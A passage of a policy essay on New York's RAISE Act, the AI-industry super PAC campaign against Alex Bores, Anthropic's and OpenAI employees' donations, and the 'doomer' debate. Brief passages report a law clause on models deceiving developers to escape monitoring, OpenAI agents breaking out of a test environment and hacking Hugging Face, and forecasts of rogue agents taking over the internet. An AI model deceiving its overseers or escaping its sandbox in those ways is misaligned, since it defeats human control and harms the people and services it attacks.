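|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Scale of harm in question | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
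| Theft of a model's weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it leads to death or injury |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

If a foreign intelligence service stole a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and nobody had yet come to harm, the June text could have required a report within 72 hours. The final text would not, though it does require a report when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is hurt.

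The bill had already lost its requirement for independent safety audits before legislators voted. Bores, who consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting it, says he removed the audits because the industry refused to accept them, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. The law firm Cooley, in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), dates the removal to the later amendments, but the June text contained no audit rule.

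Governor Kathy Hochul then demanded more changes. In a memorandum issued with her signature on 19 December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had a point about the release ban, because the June text never defined an unreasonable risk, so a developer could not have known which release might cost it $10 million. The technology industry had also been pressing for changes, as Andrews noted in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Hochul signed on condition that legislators bring the law closer to California's, and she signed those amendments on 27 March 2026.

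Some of the amendments made the law stricter. They lowered the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe and added a model's escape from its developer's control to the list of ways a catastrophe could happen. They also let a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules.

### Leading the Future's first target

On 17 November 2025, before the governor had decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, Leading the Future's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, named Bores as their first target. Their statement called the act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race, according to Newsio's *AI industry backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that the group also promised to oppose politicians in other states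 who "play political games with the future of American leadership". Three weeks later it put its budget for opposing Bores at $10 million or more, according to his article in The Nation, *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026).

Interest groups often try to defeat the lawmaker who leads the other side, and Bores was promising to take his AI agenda to Washington. Kovacevich described the group's message as a warning to anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input. Bores doesn't fit that description well, since he had consulted OpenAI and given up the audits.

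Bores's allies at the Tech Oversight Project (2025) congratulated him on the day of the announcement and said in a press release headline that the money would "bolster" his reputation on AI safety. Bores called the super PAC's spending "a credential" in his article. In February he released a national AI plan that covered children's safety, deepfakes, data centres and jobs, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026). He also proposed an "AI Dividend" that would pay people who lose their jobs to AI.

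### What the advertisements attacked

Think Big's early advertisement about a "chaotic patchwork" of state laws made the same argument as the group's statement. Before the advertisements came out, Bores guessed that the campaign against him would have little to do with policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). He was mostly right. Think Big attacked his past work at Palantir and tied him to immigration enforcement, a damaging link among Manhattan Democrats during Trump's second term. Another commercial claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him.

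Bores says he left Palantir because it signed a deal to help the first Trump administration with immigration enforcement. Bloomberg reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputes. It was odd for Leading the Future to pay for the attack, because one of its donors, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir.

The choice of subject made tactical sense, because an advertisement that described the RAISE Act accurately might have won Bores votes. In a June 2025 poll, 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the law, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

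By the candidates' televised debate on 4 June, much of the campaign revolved around Bores. Izaguirre (2026), in *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist*, counted five commercials in one break, three of them about Bores. The first was Think Big's "bought and sold" advertisement. In the second, a robotic voice played an AI super PAC funded by "Trump's megadonors" to ruin Bores. The third praised him as a champion of the working class.

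Bores's rival Lasher accused him of telling voters "half the story" by leaving out Anthropic and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, who were spending money to elect him. Another rival, Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, argued that Bores's approach to regulation would give technology companies too much control. Bores replied, "With friends like these, who needs Republicans?"

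A spokesperson for Leading the Future told The New Republic that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong" and that "Anthropic and its allies" had begun the spending war. But in New York, Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores first, in November, and the large sums for him came in response. Kovacevich's version of the argument is more defensible. He thinks the industry's investors would not have formed a super PAC if Anthropic had not first backed state AI laws in California.

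The exchange also gave voters a party cue, most clearly from the pro-regulation side. Bores and his supporters described the opponents of AI rules as Trump's donors, and he wrote that a campaign like his could "unite the Democratic Party against a common enemy". Yet the RAISE Act's sponsors in the Assembly had included Republicans such as Michael Tannousis of Staten Island. Few Republicans would have seen these advertisements, since the audience was Manhattan's Democratic primary voters, but Democrats who saw them had a reason to connect light regulation with Trump.

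### Who spent what

Reported spending for Bores ranges from $10 million to $19 million, mainly because news outlets counted different groups. Anthropic has given $20 million to the nonprofit of Public First, the network that favours stricter AI rules.

| Spender | Purpose | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | $8.15 million |
| Public First's super PACs | For Bores | $13 million |
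| You Can Push Back, Larsen's super PAC | For Bores | Up to $3.5 million |
| Smaller groups, including one backed by teachers' unions | For Bores | $2 million |
| A super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | Nearly $10 million |
| Nuestro PAC, which mobilises Latino voters | Against Lasher | Nearly $2 million |

The $13 million figure in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* covers Public First alone. It agrees with *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which found in federal records that the two AI networks together spent $21.3 million for or against Bores. Subtracting Think Big's $8.15 million leaves about $13 million. Politico's total of more than $18 million and Rogelberg's $19 million include other groups. Larsen had committed $3.5 million, and if he spent all of it, the smaller groups must have supplied about $2 million of those totals.

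Some of the lower figures were published while committees were still filing reports. The day before the vote, for example, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) put the spending linked to both networks at more than $15 million.

Leading the Future put its opponents' total at $21 million across five super PACs. That figure may have included the nearly $2 million that Nuestro PAC spent against Lasher. Hell Gate reported this spending in *Here Comes the Super PAC Tsunami* but could not say who had funded it. Adding it to Rogelberg's $19 million gives about $21 million, but Leading the Future's statement did not name the five committees, so the match could be a coincidence.

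These amounts total about $39 million, consistent with the figure Gothamist reported from federal records in *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat*. Bloomberg, a former mayor, was supporting a former aide, and nothing suggests that AI was his reason, but his money still matters in judging the race. Outside groups spent about $21 million helping Bores or attacking Lasher and about $18 million helping Lasher or attacking Bores, although Bores's supporters often described him as a lone legislator facing an industry's fortune.

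### Why the result is weak evidence about AI

Lasher won with 39.1 percent of the vote to Bores's 35.0 percent. Schlossberg took 11 percent, the scientist Nina Schwalbe took 7 percent, and George Conway, a former Republican who ran on impeaching Trump, took 6 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan*.

Bores's defeat is hard to read as a rejection of AI regulation, because Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. Politico contrasted him with Bores on the moratorium, though Bores had co-sponsored a state bill for a one-year pause. In one interview Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed. Schlossberg, who came third, criticised the RAISE Act as "watered down". Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground* suggested that Leading the Future never endorsed any of Bores's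 rivals because of their own positions on AI.

Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote after the vote that the super PAC might have done better to support Bores, according to Politico. He thought Lasher's position on data centres could hurt the industry more. Lasher told the AI companies in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Nadler, for whom he had once worked, endorsed him, as did Hochul. In the Assembly he represented the Upper West Side, Nadler's political base. He led one poll in mid-May, and Rogelberg reported that observers expected him to win. Bores's years at Palantir might have put off some Democrats even if no super PAC had mentioned the company.

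The attacks probably made Bores better known. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is on Bores's side, but Izaguirre, reporting for the Associated Press, also judged that the spending had helped Bores rather than hurt him. Neither can show how he would have done without the spending. Many little-known candidates poll in single digits seven months before a primary, and Bores also had about $18 million in supportive advertising. Moore (2026), in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, concluded that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt him.

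The attacks could have given Bores a national profile and still caused his defeat. He lost by about four points, so the advertisements would have decided the race if they moved one voter in fifty from him to Lasher. To measure their effect, a pollster would have needed to compare similar Manhattan voters who had and had not seen the commercials, and with $26 million of advertising in one district, not many voters can have missed them all.

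### Whether the attack deterred others

Most observers thought Leading the Future was trying to reach people beyond Manhattan. Molly White, a researcher who criticises the technology industry, told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on federal law. She thought the super PACs on both sides were "sending a message to other candidates". Kovacevich agreed, and described Public First's message as a promise to protect politicians who lead on regulation.

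The most specific report of fear came from Bores, who wrote a week before the vote that "Democratic leadership has already told competitive candidates to steer clear" of AI. He did not name a leader, a candidate or a document. The claim also served his campaign, because he was asking for votes partly on the grounds that his defeat would have "a chilling effect" in every legislature.

Even if party leaders did give that advice, they may have had ordinary reasons. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen the most in importance but still ranked 29th. Given that ranking, a strategist could tell a candidate in a competitive race to talk about something else. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* described Democrats as stuck between members who favour lax rules and an increasingly uneasy public, which is another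 reason to avoid the subject. The advice came before the primary, so Bores's defeat cannot have caused it, although the threats against him might have.

Hochul weakened the RAISE Act soon after the announcement, but fear of Leading the Future may not have been the reason. The group had not threatened her, and she had other reasons to change the bill. The industry was lobbying her, California offered a ready model, and Trump had signed his order against state AI laws eight days before she acted.

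Several politicians seemed undeterred by the AI industry's political spending. By the end of June, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, had published a more ambitious AI plan than Bores's and said he did not fear retaliation, according to The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book*. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest on the day Bores lost, after attacking AI super PAC money in his campaign. The White House had earlier pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. His case shows that a Republican could still run on AI safety in a conservative state in June. But politicians frightened by the money would have kept quiet, so they are harder to count.

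The attack may have deterred Leading the Future more than its opponents. A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another such negative campaign. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores and praised "strong and smart guardrails" on AI. Brad Carson, who helps to run Public First, called the race "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", and said he would welcome another like it. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". That is a fair criticism, since Public First had spent $13 million supporting a champion of AI safety who lost. Lasher's attacks on Bores's backers also suggest that help from the pro-regulation side can hurt a candidate by making them look like one company's favourite.

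Better evidence would come from checking how many of the state legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety bills in 2025 sponsor similar bills in 2027. If the attack deterred them, those who hope to run for Congress, as Bores did, should be the most likely to stop. Bills on children's online safety, which Leading the Future has not targeted, would provide a comparison. If sponsorship of both kinds of bill fell equally, the cause would more likely be something other than fear of the super PAC.

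Written guidance to candidates, or matching accounts from several who received it, would settle whether Democratic leaders gave the advice Bores says they gave. The guidance would support his explanation only if it cited the super PACs rather than poll numbers. Saved copies of campaign websites could show whether candidates removed passages on AI after 17 November 2025, much as friendly language about cryptocurrency appeared in Nevada while Fairshake was spending elsewhere. The first full state legislative sessions since the primary begin in January 2027.

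## Anthropic, OpenAI staff and the money for regulation

Most of the advertising that supported Bores came from a network called Public First. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, founded it to counter Leading the Future, which had started a few months earlier. Its largest known donor is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals, so a leading AI developer is paying to promote stricter rules for its own industry. OpenAI's president helped to fund Leading the Future, and several OpenAI employees then gave money to the other side.

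### Public First and its committees

Like Leading the Future, Public First has one super PAC for each party. But Public First takes most of its large donations through a nonprofit, Public First Action, that does not disclose its donors, while Leading the Future takes them through a super PAC that does.

| Body | Type | Role | Cash at end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Campaigns on AI policy and funds super PACs | Not public |
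| Public First PAC | Super PAC | Works with both parties | $494,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | Supports Democrats | $1.3 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | Supports Republicans | $315,000 |

Axios took the cash figures from the committees' reports to the FEC. The balances are small partly because Jobs and Democracy had just spent heavily on Bores. Between April and June it received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First PAC.

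Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in the same months, much of it from Anthropic's executives and staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. The committee passed nearly everything it raised to the Democratic arm, so most of Amodei's gift probably went there.

On 30 June Public First said it had raised more than $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). About $20 million had arrived in the previous ten days, a period that included Bores's defeat, and the organisers credited a backlash against super PAC attacks on candidates who favour regulation. The total is self-reported and may include pledges, as Leading the Future's announced totals probably did. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, so if the total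 is right, about $60 million came from other donors, most of whom have not been publicly identified.

Public First wants AI companies to disclose more about their models and wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes something stronger. It also supports limits on AI chip exports and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. The Republicans it backs include Senator Marsha Blackburn, who helped strip the moratorium from Trump's tax bill and ran for governor of Tennessee. In a press release, Stewart said that child protection, American jobs and keeping advanced technology from China "are not partisan issues", though two of these three themes would also suit Leading the Future's advertisements.

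### Anthropic's donations and the condition on them

Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February. It cited a poll in which 69 percent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations on the other side. It described the gift as support for public education about AI and for safeguards. The announcement mentioned neither candidates nor any bar on using the money in elections.

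Journalists took the gift to be campaign money. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described it as spending to back candidates who support regulation. Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*, wrote that Public First was supporting congressional candidates and that the donation would strengthen the fight against Leading the Future. A week later, Public First's Democratic arm spent $450,000 to help Bores, and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

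On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing its total to $40 million, and said both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". News outlets now described the donation differently. NDTV's *AI Firm Anthropic Donates $20 Million To Support AI Regulation Lobbying* called Public First Action a lobbying organisation and reported the restriction.

Anthropic did not contradict itself in July, because Reuters' February report had gone further than the company's own words. But neither announcement includes the grant agreement, so outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the condition applied from the start. The company's main statement on the subject went five months without any mention of the condition, which is a long time, particularly when the recipient was spending millions on a congressional primary.

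The condition stops Public First Action from spending Anthropic's money on campaign advertisements or sending it to one of its super PACs. It does much less to separate Anthropic from the campaigns, because money is fungible. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million from donors who set no conditions, and plans to spend half on explaining AI to the public and half on elections. A company then gives it another $20 million that can only be spent on explaining AI. The nonprofit can now use the company's money for all of its educational work and the original $20 million for elections, doubling its election budget without spending any of the company's money on elections.

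A restricted gift cannot raise election spending above what the other donors gave. In Public First's case that ceiling was about $60 million at the end of June, far above what the nonprofit had sent to Jobs and Democracy that spring, so the restriction probably did not limit anything Public First wanted to do. The gift might not have increased campaign spending either. If Public First would have spent nothing on public education without Anthropic, the gift freed up no other money for campaigns. Only the group's budget from before the first gift could settle that.

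Under tax law, campaigning cannot be Public First Action's primary activity, so the more it spends on education, the more it can spend on elections. The $40 million reserved for purposes other than campaigning therefore lets it spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

The condition also covers only the company's gifts. Amodei and other Anthropic staff gave to a super PAC under their own names.

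### Criticisms of Anthropic's money

Many critics suspect that Anthropic, a rich company, wants rules its competitors will struggle to meet, which David Sacks calls "regulatory capture". Compliance costs burden small developers most. Anthropic already publishes risk policies and test results for its models, so a law requiring them would change little for Anthropic and more for a rival that publishes less. Anthropic's July announcement also called for action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic presents this as a national security issue, but such action would also protect its product.

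Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related complaint to Politico in October. He said some people think AI is so dangerous that one laboratory should hold it and share out the gains, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the remark and Anthropic's reply that its proposed rules apply only to the most advanced models. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, adds that Altman wants limits and testing for frontier models but no licences for models a generation or two behind them. The two companies seem closer on which models to regulate than Altman suggested.

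Anthropic had answered the charge of self-interest in February, when it wrote that effective regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The revenue threshold in laws like the RAISE Act supports Anthropic's case. An investor in start-ups might still worry that legislators will lower the threshold later, or that the law will start to apply to a company just as it becomes a real competitor.

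If Anthropic mainly wanted to burden its rivals, it should favour duties that it already meets and resist those that could halt its own releases. Its February priorities fit that motive fairly well, since transparency rules would burden it little. In July, however, it said that transparency was no longer enough and asked for civil penalties and a way for governments to slow or block a dangerous model. As a company near the front of the field, Anthropic would be among the first affected. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon. That objection would be stronger if Anthropic later fought such a provision in a bill that was about to pass. A rule can serve both Anthropic and the public, so the company's motives do not settle whether the rule is good.

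The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and its opponents as parts of the same problem, a very small group of companies, executives and investors who want to decide how the government regulates them. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from this group to super PACs and to nonprofits that hide their donors. Public First's election money is harder to trace than Leading the Future's in one respect. FEC records list the people who paid for most of Leading the Future's work, but they list only Public First Action as the source of about three quarters of what Jobs and Democracy received last spring.

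In its defence, Anthropic announced both of its gifts, with the amounts, on its website. But those announcements don't identify the other donors, and the condition on Anthropic's money makes their identity more important. If none of that nearly $10 million was Anthropic's, somebody else paid for a large share of the campaign for Bores, and voters in Manhattan had no way to find out who. Build American AI keeps its donors private too, so neither network can easily criticise the other for secrecy.

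A third objection comes partly from people who want regulation themselves. If one company is the best-known funder of a cause, opponents can answer an argument about biological weapons by pointing at the company. Lasher used a version of this tactic against Bores. Leading the Future used it more crudely when Public First endorsed Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, calling its rival "Sam Bankman-Fried 2.0 with the same people", according to Quartz. Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to politicians before a jury convicted him of fraud. He also funded effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and whose donors pay for much AI safety work. The insult linked Public First both to him and to a movement most voters have never heard of.

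Public First's best reply is that most of its money did not come from Anthropic, but this would be more convincing if the group published its donors' names.

### The dispute inside OpenAI

Gizmodo reported that Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, the same amount they gave Leading the Future, while most of the other OpenAI executives who made political donations that year gave a few thousand dollars. Brockman said in January 2026 that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". By the spring, Leading the Future was running advertisements against Bores, and some OpenAI researchers objected.

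According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, OpenAI staff took their concerns to the company's global affairs team in May. In a meeting that one employee called tense, they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC. They were also unhappy with OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from legal liability.

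OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It also said that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations". It added in bold type that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". It also criticised astroturfing, which means passing off a paid campaign as a spontaneous one by ordinary people.

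Some employees welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show the post to people who work in Congress.

Transformer argued that OpenAI had left out important details. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, its two partisan super PACs and Build American AI. People in AI policy circles believed that he had also picked Josh Vlasto to help lead the network, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message on 3 May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt.

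Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI, and that Lehane was consulted at the start but had no current role.

These denials could all be accurate. Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million, and a good part of Leading the Future's money came from the Brockmans, so Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. No public record shows a payment from the company. Still, if the head of the nonprofit thought of OpenAI as a funder with a say, politicians and journalists could reasonably think so too. OpenAI's statement was in the present tense, so it is consistent with Lehane's account of his role in June 2026 but does not cover August 2025.

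Days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed the accounts.

Leading the Future's positions then moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. OpenAI dropped the Illinois liability bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315, which Build American AI also endorsed after it passed. Leading the Future publicly supported the RAISE Act. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed both laws. Transformer interpreted this as Leading the Future's network trying to please two funders who had begun to disagree. That is plausible, but endorsing a bill that has already passed carries little risk, and Leading the Future had other reasons to look less hostile to regulation while it was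 losing public sympathy over Bores.

### Staff donations and Brockman's second $25 million

In July, WIRED reported that seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter Leading the Future. Fearn (2026), citing that story, noted that the donors included researchers who study the risks of advanced AI. According to Mission Local, two of the seven gave $205,000 of the total, so the other five gave modest amounts. The committee spent nearly $300,000 supporting Bores.

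Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, one of the donors, had worked at OpenAI since 2022 on reducing the harm AI might do to society. He told WIRED he feared the research "will have gone to waste" without rules that hold private companies accountable. He accused Brockman of funding Leading the Future "to keep AI unregulated". Employees rarely criticise their company's president in the press and stay at the company, which suggests that OpenAI meant what it wrote about staff being free to take part in politics.

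The employees gave less than one percent of what the Brockmans had given Leading the Future, but the employees' gifts mattered because of who the donors were. A politician can attribute a warning from Anthropic to commercial rivalry, but rivalry does not explain why OpenAI's own researchers gave money to support rules on their employer.

The Brockmans had meanwhile stopped giving. Leading the Future had said that they would donate $50 million, and told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but the money did not arrive by then. About ten days after OpenAI's June statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he felt "terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company" and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The Times published the message on 30 September. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*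 (Stan, 2026) gives the sequence. Many accounts date the reversal to September, but Brockman's staff had known about it since June.

The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, also credited the staff, based on internal Slack messages. Brockman's own wording supports this account, since he called the super PAC a distraction "for people here". But the money was already overdue at the end of March, more than a month before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman may have been hesitating for other reasons, and he said in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In that case, the staff's complaints could have turned a delay into a refusal.

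By the time the news came out, the OpenAI president's connection to Leading the Future had become a greater liability. In September, about a hundred Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to reject the super PAC's money, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). OpenAI had also admitted in July that its AI agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company was now backing two bipartisan bills that would force AI laboratories to accept independent audits, which conflicted with its president's funding of opponents of AI safety laws.

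OpenAI stayed active in politics by joining a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which plans to work with local politicians against bans on data centres. Leading the Future could continue without the Brockmans' support, since Andreessen Horowitz had given it $50 million.

### Altman's verdict in October

Altman went further than Brockman in the Politico interview published on 5 October. According to InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation, he said that AI developers' spending on the midterm campaigns was plainly not working. He did not believe that political money would make people feel better about AI. He argued that the industry needed to deal with the problems that worried the public, and that many people in it did not understand this. Huxiu reported that Altman had stopped giving to candidates.

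Criticism of AI money evidently appealed to readers on both the right and the left. On the conservative website Townhall, Charles (2026) presented the remark as an admission of failure, under the headline *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. Three days before the interview, Dayen (2026), in *AI Has Become a Punching Bag*, had told the left-leaning readers of The American Prospect that the industry's biggest donors were holding back because their help might hurt a candidate.

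Altman was judging the spending by its effect on public opinion of AI. Leading the Future aimed to elect sympathetic members of Congress, and by that measure it had done well in the primaries. Altman also had an interest in saying this, because Leading the Future's reputation was hurting OpenAI. In the same interview, he was trying to distance OpenAI from the investors behind the group while insisting that OpenAI differed from Anthropic.

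### A divided industry and the party question

Anthropic makes it harder to present AI risk to voters as a Democratic cause, because it is a large American technology company that asks for regulation of its own products and pays a network with a Republican arm to promote that regulation. The dispute over OpenAI's money also makes this harder, because it was between employees and executives rather than along party lines.

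The effect on legislators may be larger than the effect on voters, few of whom follow super PAC finances. Carson has promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". For a Republican in a contested primary, that promise means there may be money to answer an attack from American Mission. This makes it less risky to disagree with party leaders about AI, which is useful only while such disagreement still exists. The two networks have supported some of the same people, including Gottheimer and Byron Donalds, the Florida Republican, so voters often can't tell where the parties stand from who backs a candidate.

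The donors are less evenly spread between the parties. Andreessen is an ally of Trump, and the Brockmans gave as much to Trump's super PAC as to Leading the Future. On the other side, Democratic organisers founded the Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for AI safety and workers' rights and against billionaires buying elections. Jobs and Democracy, Public First's Democratic arm, took in more than $13 million in spring 2026, mostly to spend on one Manhattan primary. A reporter tracing the money could fairly describe a contest between Trump's donors and Democratic organisers, but that would leave out Stewart, Blackburn and the Republicans whom Public First supported in Texas.

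Another risk is that voters who do not see AI safety as a Democratic cause will come to see it as Anthropic's, and their view of the evidence would then depend on their view of the company. This would not necessarily divide the parties, since Republicans and Democrats can distrust a technology company equally, but it would if leaders of one party started to treat Anthropic as an opponent. An early sign of the damage would probably be Republican candidates refusing help from Public First's Republican arm, much as Democratic staffers have urged their party to refuse help from Leading the Future.

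## The "doomer" label and the White House dispute with Anthropic

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering four months before the company announced its first gift to Public First. White House hostility to Anthropic therefore began before its political donations. Sacks was using language that technology investors and their allies had developed since 2023 to describe worry about advanced AI as an ideology with its own funders and followers. In February 2026 Trump tied that ideology to the left, calling Anthropic a "Radical Left" company after it refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without restrictions.

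### From "doomer" to "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In the 2000s, "doomer" meant someone who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society. The word caught on in AI during 2023, when two open letters put the idea of an AI catastrophe in the news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included industry leaders Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

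Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, reviewed the year in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*. She quoted critics who objected to a "doomer" narrative, but she also applied the label to people, writing about "AI Doomers" and the "x-risk" machine behind them. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the possibility that something wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future.) People can check a narrative against events, but when the subject is a group, they tend to ask who belongs to it and who funds it.

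In October 2023 Marc Andreessen, later one of Leading the Future's main donors, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have averted, had its development not been prevented, were "a form of murder". He listed "existential risk", along with "sustainability", "social responsibility" and "tech ethics", among the names of what he called a sixty-year campaign against technology. He also wrote that techno-optimism was not a political philosophy and that its supporters could be left-wing or right-wing. He was separating people who build things from people who would hold them back. But many conservatives already saw sustainability and social responsibility as left-wing causes, and a reader of the list could easily have put existential risk with them.

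Sacks brought the word into government. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he wrote on X in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". On 14 October, replying to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race with China (Fortune, 2026).

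Sacks made three claims, each of which could be true without the others. In August he said that the forecasts were false, in October that one company was exploiting them, and in November that donors had manufactured the public's fear.

### Whether the forecasts had failed

Sacks's August post gave four reasons for optimism. He wrote that five American companies kept overtaking each other with models that scored about the same on tests, whereas doomers had expected one model to improve itself so quickly that it left every competitor behind. Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, he said. He also argued that no single system would capture all the value, because start-ups were building specialised products on top of the general models, and that models still needed people to prompt them, check their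 work and choose their goals.

He was right about the competition, since several laboratories were still close together at the front a year later. But that weakens only the worry that one company will get far ahead. A capable model that anyone can download would make it easier to create a pathogen, even if no company has a large lead. Competition can also add to the danger if any laboratory that is careful alone would fall behind.

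Of Sacks's claims, the one about human control has held up worst. Less than a year after his post, OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Two months later, Amodei wrote that rogue agents might take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Amodei's forecast may also prove wrong. But Sacks drew a general conclusion from what models could do in one summer, and the harmlessness of weaker systems doesn't refute a prediction that much stronger ones will be dangerous.

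A better complaint from Sacks would have been that many forecasters never said when they expected the harm to appear or which abilities would cause it. Such a forecast can't be proven wrong, and legislators have little reason to act on it. The RAISE Act partly addresses this problem by requiring published frameworks.

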